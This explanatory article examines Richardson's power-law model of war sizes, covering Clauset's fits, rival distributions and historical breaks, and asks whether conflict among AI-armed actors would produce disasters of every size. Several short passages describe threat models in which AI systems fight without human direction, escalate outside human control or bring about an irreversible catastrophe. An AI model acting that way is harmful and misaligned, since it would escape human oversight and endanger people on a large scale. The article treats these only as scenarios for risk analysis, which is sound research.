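# War-size power laws as a model for conflict among AI-armed actors

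## The war-size model and why it is applied to AI

The war-size model is a statistical description of how often wars begin and how many people they kill. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist and meteorologist, proposed it in the 1940s. It is best known for its finding that most wars are small and a few are enormous, with no obvious gap between the two. The model has been applied to AI because several states, organisations or AI systems may come to fight with, or through, advanced AI. If their conflicts resembled past wars, the resulting disasters would come in all sizes, contrary to the view that AI disasters are all-or-nothing. This is a conjecture based on analogy, since nobody has observed enough such conflicts to count them.

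### Richardson's two claims

Richardson (1881–1953) came from a Quaker family in the north of England. According to Brian Hayes's *Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (American Scientist, 2002), Richardson left a post in weather research in 1916 to drive for the Friends' Ambulance Unit in France, and worked out most of his first trial weather forecast between tours at the front. He later applied the same mathematics to war, starting with arms races, which he described with a pair of linked equations in which each country arms in response to the other. But that approach assumes that arms cause wars, and Richardson thought theories of war should be tested against data on actual wars. From about 1940 until his death, he compiled a list of them. The list gave his theory little support, because he found a preparatory arms race in only 13 of 315 conflicts.

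Richardson classified conflicts by death toll. People disagree about what counts as a war, but *The Distribution of Wars in Time* (Richardson, 1944) estimates that ten years after the fighting, the number of deaths is nearly always known to within a factor of three. He graded each conflict by the base-10 logarithm of its deaths, so a war with a million dead has magnitude 6. The 315 conflicts each caused about 300 deaths or more and cover roughly 1820 to 1950. Only the two World Wars reached magnitude 7, and according to *American Scientist* they account for about 60% of all deaths from deliberate killing in the period, including murders.

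Richardson's first claim was that the sizes of wars follow a power law, meaning that frequency falls by a fixed factor each time size grows by a fixed factor. He wanted the law to cover everything from a single murder to a world war. Data were weak in the middle of that range, because riots and raids are too small for historians and too political for criminologists, so he interpolated. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, describes the original analysis as covering only interstate wars, whereas Hayes describes a single list of civil and international wars. Hayes is probably right about the list, since the Taiping Rebellion and the American Civil War, both civil wars, are near the top. Modern work on interstate wars therefore tests a narrower claim than Richardson's.

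Richardson's second claim was that wars begin at random at a constant average rate. If every year has many occasions for war, each with the same small chance of starting one, the number of new wars per year follows the Poisson distribution, which also describes radioactive decay. Richardson checked this against a list of 299 outbreaks between 1500 and 1931, about 0.69 a year. The distribution predicts 216 years with no outbreak, 150 with one and 52 with two; the list has 223, 142 and 48.

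The agreement holds for single years and for three-year blocks, but it fails for blocks of 9, 27 and 54 years. The quietest 54-year block had 16 outbreaks and the busiest had 54, which is too wide a spread for chance. Yet he found no steady trend across the whole period, which had 143 outbreaks in its first half and 156 in its second. The rate seems to change over a generation and then return to its earlier level.

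Clauset found the constant-rate model plausible for the 95 interstate wars from 1823 to 2003, which began 1.91 years apart on average. But *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) found that the time between one conflict and the next for the same two states follows a power law, so a given pair has clusters of conflict and very long quiet spells. Both findings can be true, because pooling many pairs obscures the pattern within each.

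The two claims are separable. If a new technology such as AI doubled the onset rate (the number of new wars per year) and did nothing else, there would be twice as many wars of every size, and the proportions between sizes would stay the same. Richardson's model is also stationary, meaning that the rules for producing wars do not change over time, which is a strong assumption for a century that includes AI.

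### How a power law works

In symbols, the density of wars of size $x$, meaning how thickly wars cluster around that size, is

$$p(x) \propto x^{-\alpha} \quad \text{for } x \ge x_{\min}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the scaling exponent and $x_{\min}$ is the minimum size, below which the law makes no claim. In Clauset's fit the minimum is 7,061 battle deaths, which leaves 51 of the 95 wars. Adding up the density from $x$ to infinity gives the chance that a war is at least size $x$:

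$$P(X \ge x) = \left(\frac{x}{x_{\min}}\right)^{-(\alpha - 1)}$$

Clauset's estimate of $\alpha$ for interstate wars is 1.53, so the tail exponent, $\alpha - 1$, is 0.53. Since $10^{0.53}$ is about 3.4, wars above a given size become about 3.4 times rarer each time that size increases tenfold. Of 100 wars with at least 10,000 deaths each, about 30 would reach 100,000 deaths, about 9 would reach a million, and two or three would reach ten million.

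If an exponential distribution is tuned so that the same 30 wars in 100 reach 100,000 deaths, only between one and two wars in a million reach a million deaths. A power law is called "heavy-tailed" because the share of wars falls much more slowly as size increases. A smaller tail exponent makes the tail heavier. With an exponent of 0.4, wars at least ten times larger would be only 2.5 times rarer.

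In Clauset's example, if the heights of Americans followed a power law with the real average of 1.7 metres, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. The mean of such a distribution can be far above the typical value. *Great power conflict*, a guide from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the median interstate war at 8,000 battle deaths and the mean at 334,000. With a tail exponent below 1, the mean of an ideal power law is infinite, and each new record war raises the observed average.

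A war cannot kill more people than are alive, so the mean size of real wars cannot be infinite. The distribution of war sizes must therefore have a cutoff, a size beyond which it falls faster than a power law or stops. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) builds its method on the population bound. The cutoff can be no larger than the world's population, but it may be much smaller, and the record of past wars provides little evidence about sizes that no war has reached.

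### A continuum is a weaker claim than a power law

People often confuse three properties of a distribution. It may be heavy-tailed. It may have no gaps, so that every range of sizes between small and total has a real chance of occurring. It may also be an exact power law, in which frequency falls by the same factor with each tenfold increase in size.

A distribution can have some of these properties without the others. Actual human heights have no gaps and no heavy tail. A log-normal distribution (one in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve) has a heavy tail and no gaps, but large events thin out faster and faster, so it is not a power law. In a world with many modest wars and one rare mechanism that kills nearly everybody, war sizes would have a heavy tail and a gap in the middle.

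The claim that AI disasters would form a continuum requires only that there be no gaps in the range of sizes. It does not require an exact power law, which is the hardest of the three properties to establish. *War size distribution* (González-Val, 2015) pooled wars between states, civil wars and wars between states and non-state groups. It found a power law plausible, but its test could not favour one over a log-normal, which would also produce a continuum. The absence of gaps does not show how common large disasters are, so estimating risk with the model also requires knowing the tail of the distribution.

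Gaps in the distribution are also hard to detect in a short record, because even a distribution without gaps will often leave an empty stretch near the top. In a sample drawn from a perfect power law with a tail exponent of 0.53, the largest war would be at least ten times the size of the second largest about 30% of the time.

### The inference from past wars to AI

Written out, the argument has three premises and a conclusion.

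1. **Past wars came in all sizes, with no gap between the moderate and the enormous.** Statistical fits to the historical record test this.
2. **The causes of that pattern would also act among several AI-armed actors.** Year-by-year data on how single wars grow and simulations of many actors bear on this, as do experiments and field observation of AI in conflict.
3. **AI would not break the pattern.** The tests are whether earlier upheavals changed the distribution, and what faster escalation and cheaper fighting would do to it.
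4. **So disasters from conflict among AI-armed actors would form a continuum.** Estimates of the chance of an extinction-scale war, and expert judgement on whether AI adds a separate class of total outcomes, bear on the conclusion directly.

Researchers do not agree on what causes the power law in war sizes. The political scientist Lars-Erik Cederman (2003), in *Modeling the Size of Wars*, called Richardson's finding "a regularity in search of a theory". He proposed explaining it by self-organised criticality, in which a system of many connected parts builds up strain and releases it in avalanches of every size, as a sandpile does. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) instead examines how deaths accumulate over the course of a single war. In its analysis, differences in duration account for only about 15% of the variation in severity.

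If the spread of war sizes comes from strain among many connected states, it should carry over to AI-armed actors only where they are numerous and similarly entangled. If it comes from decisions to escalate within a war, the analogy depends on who or what makes those decisions. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how bad could a war get* makes a related point from a statistical perspective, arguing that learning more about the far tail requires a theory of what drives wars. It considers a power law plausible but notes that few analyses have compared it with its rivals.

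Not knowing what causes the pattern also weakens the premise that AI would leave it unchanged. Clauset points out that the pattern appears to have held steady through enormous changes in population, technology and the methods of war, and calls this a mystery. That stability is a reason to expect it to persist with AI too, but without knowing what explains the stability, nobody can say whether AI is the kind of change that would disrupt the pattern.

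*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* makes a similar inference. It says that a technology's novelty alone is a poor reason to expect catastrophe, since many technologies have arrived without one. A better reason, it says, is that the technology shares properties with past causes of catastrophe, such as coordinated groups seeking resources, land or power. AI-armed rivals could clearly fit that description. This supports treating war as a relevant precedent, but it does not show how large the wars would be. It also does not apply to AI disasters that involve no fighting, such as an accident or a bloodless seizure of power.

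Searches up to October 2026 turned up no study that fits a size distribution to conflict among AI-armed actors. The nearest thing is the 80,000 Hours guide, which sets the heavy tail of past wars beside the worry that AI could quicken the pace of war and let it escalate outside human control. Its tail still comes entirely from wars without AI. (The performance of AI models also follows power laws as the models grow, but those curves describe test scores and carry no information about the sizes of disasters.)

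### Three kinds of AI-armed actor

"AI-armed actor" covers three rather different cases, and the analogy weakens from one to the next.

A state that uses AI weapons is the AI-armed actor most like those in past wars. It has a government, a population and territory, and people still decide when it stops fighting. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss this case in *Superintelligence Strategy*, warning that AI could upset the balance between the great powers and make a war among them more likely.

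Data on interstate wars exclude by definition an organisation run largely by AI, such as a company or armed group in which AI systems do most of the planning and a few humans hold formal control. Civil wars and wars between states and non-state groups are therefore probably the closer precedent. Clauset notes that civil wars have different causes from interstate wars and that relatively fewer of them are large. The record is thinner for wars with no state on either side. González-Val excluded 62 of them because he could not establish the populations involved.

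War size is harder to measure when AI systems fight with no government or owner directing them. The Correlates of War project, the standard source of war data, counts a conflict as a war only if it causes at least 1,000 combatant deaths within twelve months. Two AI systems could wreck power grids and factories while fighting each other without killing any combatants, and the conflict would not be recorded as a war. Comparing it with past wars would require counting civilian deaths or some other kind of damage, and the exponents for battle deaths may not apply to those measures.

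### Why the setting is gradual and has several powers

The analogy makes most sense if advanced AI arrives over years and in several places. Rivals would then stay close enough in strength to clash without any single clash deciding the overall outcome, and there would be time for small conflicts to happen and for people to stop some of them. If one actor instead pulled far ahead within weeks, there would be at most one contest, which that actor would probably win outright, and a model of many wars would be of little use.

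Even then, at the historical rate, a five-year transition would contain only two or three interstate wars, and perhaps one or two of them would pass the 7,061-death threshold. That is too few to estimate a distribution from. The continuum therefore has to be a claim about probabilities, that a middling disaster was a real possibility in each war, whatever actually happened.

A gradual arrival does not guarantee the continuum either. *Catastrophe through Chaos* describes almost exactly this setting. Humans keep a lot of influence and each actor behaves plausibly given its incentives, but the scenario still ends in an irreversible catastrophe. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) considers the period in which AI automates scientific and technological research. Military technology would then change much faster, and some of the conditions that sustain the present peace could disappear,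 possibly leaving no peaceful arrangement that every side has an interest in keeping. Several powers could still exist at that point, but under conditions quite unlike those that produced the wars on Richardson's list.

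## Statistical fits to the sizes of past wars

The evidence that past wars came in all sizes comes from a fairly small number of wars. Most modern tests use the 95 interstate wars between 1823 and 2003 in the Correlates of War data. The smallest killed 1,000 combatants, the minimum under the project's definition. The largest, the Second World War, killed 16,634,907 by the project's count, and a quarter of the wars killed more than 26,625. A state counts as a participant if it committed 1,000 troops or suffered 100 battle deaths.

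The largest war on the list is more than 16,000 times the size of the smallest. Researchers disagree about which curve describes this spread, and the choice matters because the curves differ most for wars larger than any on the list.

### How the fitting works

A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes. For decades researchers fitted a line to their data on such a graph and measured its slope. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, showed that this method can be badly wrong. They generated 10,000 numbers from a power law with an exponent of 2.5. Straight lines fitted to histograms of the numbers gave exponents between about 1.2 and 1.5, with error bars that did not reveal the error. They also found that samples of 100 numbers from a log-normal and from an exponential distribution looked roughly straight on the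 same kind of graph.

Their alternative is now the usual method for war data, and it can change a paper's conclusion. González-Val claimed "strong support" for a power law in war sizes in an August 2014 draft, but "moderate support" in the January 2015 version, which uses this method.

The method starts by choosing the minimum size, $x_{\min}$, since real data rarely follow a power law all the way down. It tries each size on the list as the minimum, fits a power law to the wars at or above it, and measures the largest vertical distance between the data and the fitted curve:

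$$D = \max_{x \ge x_{\min}} |S(x) - P(x)|$$

Here $S(x)$ is the cumulative share of the actual wars and $P(x)$ is the share that the fitted curve predicts. The method chooses the minimum that gives the smallest $D$. A minimum that is too low includes wars that do not follow the power law, and one that is too high discards good data. In a deliberately hard test on artificial data, Clauset and colleagues needed about 1,000 observations above the minimum to locate it well, far more than any list of wars provides.

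For a given minimum, the best estimate of the exponent is the one that makes the observed sizes most probable (the maximum likelihood estimate). To find it, divide the size of each of the $n$ wars in the tail by $x_{\min}$, take natural logarithms and call their average $L$. The estimate is

$$\hat{\alpha} = 1 + \frac{1}{L}$$

with a standard error of about $(\hat{\alpha} - 1)/\sqrt{n}$. A commentary on a University of Oslo web page gives a helpful way to see this: if sizes follow a power law, their logarithms follow an ordinary exponential distribution. The rate at which that distribution falls is the tail exponent, $\alpha - 1$, which the formula estimates as $1/L$. Because each war enters through its logarithm, no single giant war can dominate the estimate.

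A power law can be fitted to any data, even data that don't follow one, so the next step is to test the fit. A computer generates thousands of artificial lists of war sizes, drawing sizes at or above the minimum from the fitted power law and sizes below it from the real data. It then fits a new power law to each list and records the distance $D$ between the list and its fit. The p-value is the share of artificial lists that have a larger $D$ than the real list. A high p-value here counts in favor of the power law, although most readers will be used to looking for a low one. Clauset and colleagues reject the power law if the p-value is 0.1 or below.

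Passing that test only makes the power law plausible. The last step is to compare it with rival curves by calculating how probable the data are under each curve and taking the logarithm of the ratio. A positive result favours the power law, and a negative one favours the rival. A second p-value gives the chance of a result at least this far from zero if the two curves fit equally well. Here a low value means that the sign is reliable enough to choose between them.

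### Clauset's fit to interstate wars

*Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018) applies this approach to the 95 wars, and the 2019 chapter presents the same fit. The exponent is 1.53 ± 0.07 above a minimum of 7,061 battle deaths, which leaves 51 wars in the tail. The p-value is 0.78, so about four in five artificial lists drawn from a true power law fit worse than the actual wars. The geometric mean size of the wars in the tail is about 47,000 deaths, or about 6.6 times the minimum.

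The 44 smaller wars do not fit a power law because their part of the curve bends slightly too much. Clauset suggests that different processes may produce wars below the threshold. Dropping the smaller wars also discards nearly half of the list. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård (2020) instead model the full distribution of battle deaths, mainly to test whether it changed over time.

Clauset puts the chance of at least one war as large as the Second World War at 43% per century, assuming that the rules for producing wars stay constant. This estimate comes mostly from counting past wars, not from fitting a power law. The simulations that the chapter describes draw each war's size at random from the 95 actual sizes, one of which is that of the Second World War. About 52 wars begin per century, so the chance of drawing that size at least once is $1 - (94/95)^{52}$, or about 42%.

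The fitted curve gives about 37%. Moving the exponent by one standard error in either direction changes that to 23% or 55%. So even for a size that has already occurred, we can estimate the risk only to within a factor of about two. The record contains no larger wars, so any estimate beyond that size depends on the curve.

### Averages and forecasts when the mean is infinite

An ideal power law with $\alpha$ below 2 has an infinite mean, so the average size of wars drawn from it does not converge as the list grows. At Clauset's exponent, a list ten times as long would typically have an average nearly eight times as large, because a longer list is more likely to include an extremely large war.

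The historical average depends heavily on one war. 80,000 Hours gives a mean of 334,000 battle deaths per war. If that figure refers to these 95 wars, they killed about 32 million combatants in total, just over half of them in the Second World War. Without that war, the average drops to about 160,000. Someone in 1913 who used the average of the wars up to then to predict the next century's losses would have greatly underestimated them, however careful the arithmetic.

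Forecasts of expected deaths have the same problem, but worse. War sizes have an upper limit, so the true mean is finite, but it depends on where that limit lies. At this exponent, each tenfold increase in the limit roughly triples the expected size of a war. Nobody knows the limit, so any estimate of expected deaths rests largely on a guess about it. The chance of exceeding a given size depends much less on the limit, at least within the range of recorded wars, and this is the chance Clauset forecasts.

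### Rival curves fit about as well

Clauset and colleagues had already applied their method to 115 wars from 1816 to 1980, measuring size as battle deaths per 10,000 people in the warring nations. The power law passed the goodness-of-fit test, with an exponent of 1.7 ± 0.2 and a p-value of 0.20. They then compared it with four other distributions.

The exponential failed badly. The other three did slightly better than the power law, but not decisively: the log-normal (p = 0.46), the stretched exponential (p = 0.44), and a power law with an exponential cutoff (p = 0.19). The stretched exponential thins out faster than a power law but more slowly than an exponential. A footnote in *how bad could a war get* wrongly calls it a poor fit to the war data, when it fits as well as the log-normal.

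González-Val did not find a significant difference in fit between the power law and the log-normal across 447 wars: 95 interstate, 190 within states and 162 between a state and a non-state group abroad. The p-values were 0.18 for the power law's fit and 0.49 for the comparison. González-Val also fitted both distributions to armed conflicts in each year from 1989 to 2010. The power law was rejected in 8 of the 22 years and did not fit significantly better than the log-normal in any of them. These yearly results are weaker evidence than the pooled result because each sample has only 30 to 53 conflicts and counts deaths in one year instead of over a whole war.

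A longer record also leaves the power law in doubt. *Pattern Analysis of World Conflicts over the past 600 years* (2018) found that a log-normal distribution fit war deaths best, but it did not rule out a power law. After dividing deaths by world population, it fitted a power law that accounts for 99.9% of the variation. That figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because Clauset and colleagues warn that a power law can account for most of the variation even in data that do not follow one.

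Across the full range of the interstate data, a generalised gamma distribution (a flexible family that includes the stretched exponential) fits best, and the power law ranks eleventh. This comparison puts the power law at some disadvantage, because it includes the small wars that Clauset's version deliberately leaves out. But it does mean that nothing in the data singles out the power law, and someone who had never heard of Richardson would have little reason to choose it apart from its simplicity.

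### Why 51 wars cannot decide

The likelihood tests cannot distinguish the curves because the curves barely differ over the range of the data. The table compares Clauset's power law with a log-normal that has a median of about 300 deaths and a standard deviation of about 1.5 powers of ten, chosen to give almost the same number of wars above 100,000 deaths. Each entry is the expected number of wars among 51 that pass the 7,061-death threshold.

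| Battle deaths of at least | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| 1 million | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| 16.6 million (Second World War) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 166 million | 0.25 | 0.014 |

At a million deaths, the power-law and log-normal curves differ by about one war. The Second World War is some evidence for the power law, but under this log-normal, a list of 51 wars would include one that large about one time in six. At ten times the size of the Second World War, the curves differ by a factor of about 17, and the record can't show which is right.

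Clauset and colleagues ran a more general version of this check. With samples of up to about 100, data from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential all passed the power-law test on average. Even far larger samples may not separate a power law from a log-normal, because they describe the two as nearly equal over realistic ranges. Clauset's p-value of 0.78 is therefore weaker evidence for a power law than it appears, since 51 values drawn from a log-normal or an exponential would often pass too.

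The test is also fairly insensitive at the top of the range, which matters most for catastrophes. Five of the 51 wars could be misplaced and $D$ would change by only about 0.1. A cutoff just above the size of the Second World War would not show up in the data at all. Even for earthquakes, a textbook example of a power law, Clauset and colleagues firmly rejected the pure form and found that it needed a cutoff, but they had data on 19,302 Californian earthquakes. A similar cutoff in war sizes could not be detected with the wars available.

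The case for a heavy tail still seems overwhelming. An exponential distribution with the same average as the wars in Clauset's tail would give each war less than one chance in a billion of being at least as large as the Second World War. The formal test on the interstate data gives only weak support for the power law over the exponential, but that is probably because so much of the evidence comes from one or two enormous wars, and the test treats such evidence as noisy.

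The list also has no visible gap in the range of sizes where it has many wars. A gap there would flatten part of the cumulative curve and increase $D$, so the good fit makes one unlikely. The first premise of the AI argument therefore holds up fairly well for sizes up to the World Wars, but these data provide no support for it at larger sizes.

### Whose deaths count, and what counts as one war

*how bad could a war get* puts total deaths in the Second World War, the largest war, at about 65 million, roughly four times the battle deaths. It says the ratio of civilian to battle deaths is usually about one to one, with a lot of variation, which would make the total only twice the battle deaths. If the ratio were the same in every war, counting all deaths would shift the curve to the right without changing the exponent. If the ratio rises with war size, as this one example hints, the tail is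 heavier for all deaths than for battle deaths.

Dividing by population changes the ranking of wars as well as the exponent. The Paraguayan War of 1864–70 was deadlier than either World War relative to the combined population of the countries involved. González-Val's exponent rises from 1.74 for raw deaths to 1.90 for relative deaths. Clauset objects to such adjustments because they assume that violence grows in proportion to population. Dividing by world population, for instance, implies that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen more violent. The objection is good if the aim is to learn how wars arise, but weaker if the aim is to estimate what share of humanity a war might kill.

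The fits are less sensitive to errors in the death counts than one might expect. Doubling the Second World War's toll would lower Clauset's exponent by less than 0.01, because the formula uses only the logarithm of the toll. Random errors in every count would also leave the slope of the far tail unchanged. *how bad could a war get* raises the concern that revised counts could change the estimates in important ways, but that would require errors that grow or shrink with the size of the war.

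Deciding where one war ends and another begins is a more serious problem. The Second World War is a single entry in the list, but a historian could reasonably treat the fighting in Europe and in the Pacific as two linked wars. Splitting it into two equal halves would lower the exponent only from 1.53 to about 1.51. But the list would then contain no war of 16.6 million deaths, so in a simulation that draws from the list, the chance of another war that size would fall from 43% to zero.

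Splitting wars into individual violent events changes the exponent much more. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) found exponents spread around 2.5 for these events, compared with 1.5 to 1.7 for whole wars. At 2.5, events at least ten times larger are about 32 times rarer, while for whole wars at Clauset's exponent they are only 3.4 times rarer. When the study built artificial wars by adding up such events, the totals had exponents in the range observed for real wars. The heavy tail for wars therefore depends partly on adding up all the events in a conflict, and comparing individual AI incidents with whole wars would mean comparing two quite different distributions.

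The interstate list also leaves out many countries before the Second World War, because the project's test of statehood relies on recognition by Britain or France. A colonial war against an unrecognised kingdom goes into a separate category, and a war between two such kingdoms goes into another. If the excluded countries fought unusually large or small wars, the exponent is biased, and it is hard to say in which direction. Project Mars is a dataset that drops the recognition test and counts conventional wars with at least 500 battlefield deaths, but the power law and the log-normal fit its wars about equally well too.

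### How far the published exponents spread

The informal review in *how bad could a war get* covers six papers and a book, whose exponents range from 1.35 to 1.74, with a mean of 1.60. Only two of the seven works tested any alternative to the power law. *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* (2016) adds maximum-likelihood estimates from three databases. The table lists these results alongside the fits already described.

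| Source | Data | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Clauset | Interstate wars, 1823–2003 | 1.53 ± 0.07 |
| Clauset and colleagues | Wars, 1816–1980, deaths relative to population | 1.7 ± 0.2 |
| González-Val | Interstate, civil and extra-state wars, 1816–2007 | 1.74 ± 0.11 |
| González-Val | The same wars, deaths relative to population | 1.90 ± 0.12 |
| *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | Peace Research Institute Oslo, 1946–2008 | 1.54 ± 0.06 |
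| *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | Correlates of War, all war types, 1816–2007 | 1.63 ± 0.03 |
| *Fat tailed distributions for deaths in conflicts and disasters* | Uppsala Conflict Data Program, 1989–2014 | 1.64 ± 0.07 |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different mixes of wars. Civil wars include relatively fewer large ones, so pooling them with interstate wars should raise the exponent, and the pooled estimates are higher than Clauset's. Most of the rows reuse the Correlates of War data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent estimates would be. The error bars are calculated assuming a power law, so they leave out uncertainty about whether it is the right curve.

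All of these values are below 2, so each implies an infinite mean for an ideal power law. Small differences between them have larger effects at larger war sizes. Of 1,000 wars with at least 10,000 deaths each, about 89 would reach ten million deaths with an exponent of 1.35, but only about 6 would with an exponent of 1.74. This 15-fold gap grows by a factor of about 2.5 with each further tenfold increase in size.

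## Whether earlier upheavals changed the distribution

Nobody can yet check whether AI will change the distribution of war sizes, but earlier upheavals offer a rough test. Over the past five centuries, states acquired mass armies, railways, aircraft and nuclear weapons. If none of these changed the distribution, AI might not change it either. If one did, its similarities to AI would help in judging whether AI might do the same.

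### The break at the French Revolution

The clearest evidence of a change comes from *Testing Clausewitz* (Cederman, Warren and Sornette, 2011). Carl von Clausewitz, a Prussian general who fought Napoleon, later wrote that the French Revolution had removed the old limits on war by making it the business of the whole people. To test this, the researchers extended a list of wars by the political scientist Jack Levy to 118 wars between 1495 and 1997, all involving at least one major power and excluding colonial wars.

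They used extreme value theory, which deals with the largest events in a sample instead of its average. The wars fit a power law above 10,000 battle deaths, so they took that as the minimum size and estimated the tail exponent separately for wars before and after 1789. The counts in the table come from their published list.

| | Before 1789 | From 1789 |
|---|---|---|
| Wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths | 53 | 19 |
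| At least 100,000 | 10 | 10 |
| At least 1 million | 2 | 5 |
| Tail exponent | 0.65 ± 0.1 | 0.35 ± 0.07 |

Each tenfold increase in size made wars about 4.5 times rarer before the Revolution, but only about 2.2 times rarer afterwards. A difference this large would be unlikely if the exponent had stayed the same (p = 0.0045). A second test, which does not assume a power law, also points to a change (p = 0.022). The later exponent is lower than Clauset's 0.53 for all interstate wars, probably in part because wars involving a major power can grow larger.

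Cederman and colleagues also tested whether their choice of 1789 as the dividing year was arbitrary. For each year, they compared the wars of the previous 75 years with those of the next 75. The difference was significant at the 95% confidence level only for dividing years between 1780 and 1790. At the 90% level, the range widened to 1770–1810, and a temporary decline after the Thirty Years' War and a temporary rise in the late seventeenth century also appeared as weaker breaks.

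The date is less certain than this suggests, because the list has only 11 wars with at least 10,000 deaths between 1710 and 1785, and six in the following 75 years. The period before 1789 was not uniform either. Applying the same estimator to the published list gives a tail exponent of about 0.93 for wars before the Thirty Years' War and about 0.50 from that war until 1788. The gap between 0.50 and 0.35 could easily be chance. The split at the Thirty Years' War was chosen in hindsight and falls just before the largest war of the period, so it is not a rival finding. But the tail may have thickened over two centuries, as states built standing armies, rather than in a single step.

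The death counts also come from different sources, Levy's figures up to 1815 and newer datasets from 1823, which makes the break harder to interpret. The World Wars alone do not explain the break, because without them the later exponent is about 0.43, still well below 0.65.

### Why mobilisation and not weapons

Cederman and colleagues attribute the break to nationalism. Earlier rulers fought with mercenaries and professional soldiers, who were expensive. A nation-state could raise a mass army by appealing to its citizens' loyalty. Citizens are also easier to persuade when the enemy is already arming, so mobilisation by one side makes it easier for the other.

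Their model of this process has a simple form. Let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be the numbers of soldiers that two states have mobilised, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ their populations. The first state's army grows at the rate

$$\frac{dS_1}{dt} = g\left(\frac{S_1}{N_1}\right)^{b}\left(\frac{S_2}{N_2}\right)^{c}$$

Here $g$ is a constant, $b$ describes how a state's own mobilisation feeds on itself, and $c$ describes how it responds to the enemy's. A matching equation governs the second state. The two armies then grow roughly in proportion, and each follows

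$$\frac{dS}{dt} = K S^{\,b+c}$$

If $b + c$ is greater than 1, growth keeps accelerating. Suppose war breaks out at a random moment in this race and kills in proportion to the number of soldiers. The armies pass through each successive size faster than the last, so fewer wars begin at large sizes. The density of wars of size $S$ is proportional to the time the armies spend near that size, so it follows a power law, $S^{-(b+c)}$, with a scaling exponent $\alpha$ of $b + c$.

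On this account, $b + c$ fell from 1.65 to 1.35 around the Revolution. The lower exponent means stronger feedback, because $S/N$ is a fraction and raising a fraction to a lower power gives a larger number. With 1% of each population under arms and everything else equal, mobilisation would be about four times as fast after the change.

The model shows that mobilisation could have produced the break, but not that it did. It bases deaths on the number of soldiers when war breaks out, but in the World Wars mobilisation peaked in 1917 and 1945, years after the fighting began. Cederman and colleagues also consider a version in which war becomes more likely as the race goes on. This multiplies the tail exponent by $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ measures how strongly outbreaks cluster late in the race. A $\gamma$ of about 0.46 would lower the exponent from 0.65 to 0.35 without any change in the feedback.

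Some more direct evidence for the mechanism comes from the share of each state's population in the military, which followed a power law across states in 1917 and 1945 but not in the peacetime years 1910 and 1938. However, annual figures are too coarse to show which state was responding to which.

Population growth and better weapons are the obvious alternative explanations for the break. Cederman and colleagues tested the first by dividing each war's deaths by world population in the year it began, and the second by dividing them by world income per head, as a stand-in for technology. The break remained after both adjustments. They add that historians date industry's main effect on warfare to the late nineteenth century, and that none of the major "revolutions in military affairs" in their sources coincides with the break.

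The argument from timing is stronger than the one from division, because railways and factory-made weapons came too late to explain a break around 1790, whatever their effect on later wars. Dividing the deaths in every war in a period by the same number leaves the exponent unchanged, so the adjustment can change the exponent only by removing the effects of growth within each period. It tests whether better weapons multiplied the deaths in every war by a similar factor, not whether they made small wars more likely to become large.

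Since 1816, interstate wars in Europe, Asia and the Middle East have had tail exponents too similar to tell apart, despite large differences in wealth and institutions. This is modest further evidence that technology does not determine the exponent, since one would expect the regions to differ somewhat if it did. But the list of wars is short, and splitting it three ways makes differences easy to miss.

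### The lull since 1945

No war since 1945 has come close to the size of the World Wars. This period, which the historian John Lewis Gaddis called the "Long Peace" in 1986, began as nuclear weapons arrived. If the lull reflects a real change in how wars arise, the distribution of war sizes has shifted at least once since the Revolution.

Clauset tested whether chance could explain why large wars became less frequent after 1939. He counted the deadliest quarter of the 95 interstate wars as large. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, an average of one every 6.2 years, and five began between 1940 and 2003, an average of one every 12.8 years. He then simulated alternative histories under his stationary model, keeping each war's actual start year and redrawing only its size.

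About 62% of these simulated histories contain a lull at least as long and as quiet as the real one. About 11% contain a burst like that of 1914–1939, with ten large wars. When Clauset ran the simulations forward from 2003, he found that the lull would have to last about another hundred years to become statistically significant evidence of a change. Even a complete absence of large wars would shorten that time by only a few decades.

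The 62% is the chance of a lull somewhere in the 181 years, but people who credit nuclear weapons or the United Nations have a particular date in mind. If the 24 large wars had begun at random times between 1823 and 2003, five or fewer would have fallen after 1939 about 10% of the time. The lull is therefore less ordinary than it seems from the 62%, but this is still weak evidence of a change, especially since the dividing line puts the Second World War in the more violent period.

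Other researchers estimated the most likely date of a change instead of choosing one in advance. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Cunen, Hjort and Nygård, 2020) analysed the same number of interstate wars and found 1950 the most likely. An earlier analysis by Cunen and Hjort found 1965, according to *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, an article from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Hjort told PRIO that their analysis covered only the 51 largest wars. He also told Apollon, a Norwegian research magazine, that the break could have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War, though he thought the difference between the two periods was clear.

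Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, allowed for any number of breaks and included civil and colonial wars. Their algorithm divides the sequence of wars into segments, favouring cuts that make each segment more uniform but adding a penalty for every extra cut. The breaks it finds depend on the penalty, so they used two penalties and trusted the breaks that appeared with both. In the raw Correlates of War data, those breaks fall just before the First World War and just after the Second. They found no break in wars between non-state groups. The published version, *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths* (2020), also reports changes in the early to mid-nineteenth century and around the end of the Cold War.

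A break on each side of the World Wars may mean that the years from about 1910 to 1950 were unusually violent and that the world then returned to something like its earlier state, rather than making a lasting move towards peace. Clauset's counts fit this reading fairly well. They imply nine large wars between 1823 and 1913, or about one every ten years, which is fairly close to the postwar rate.

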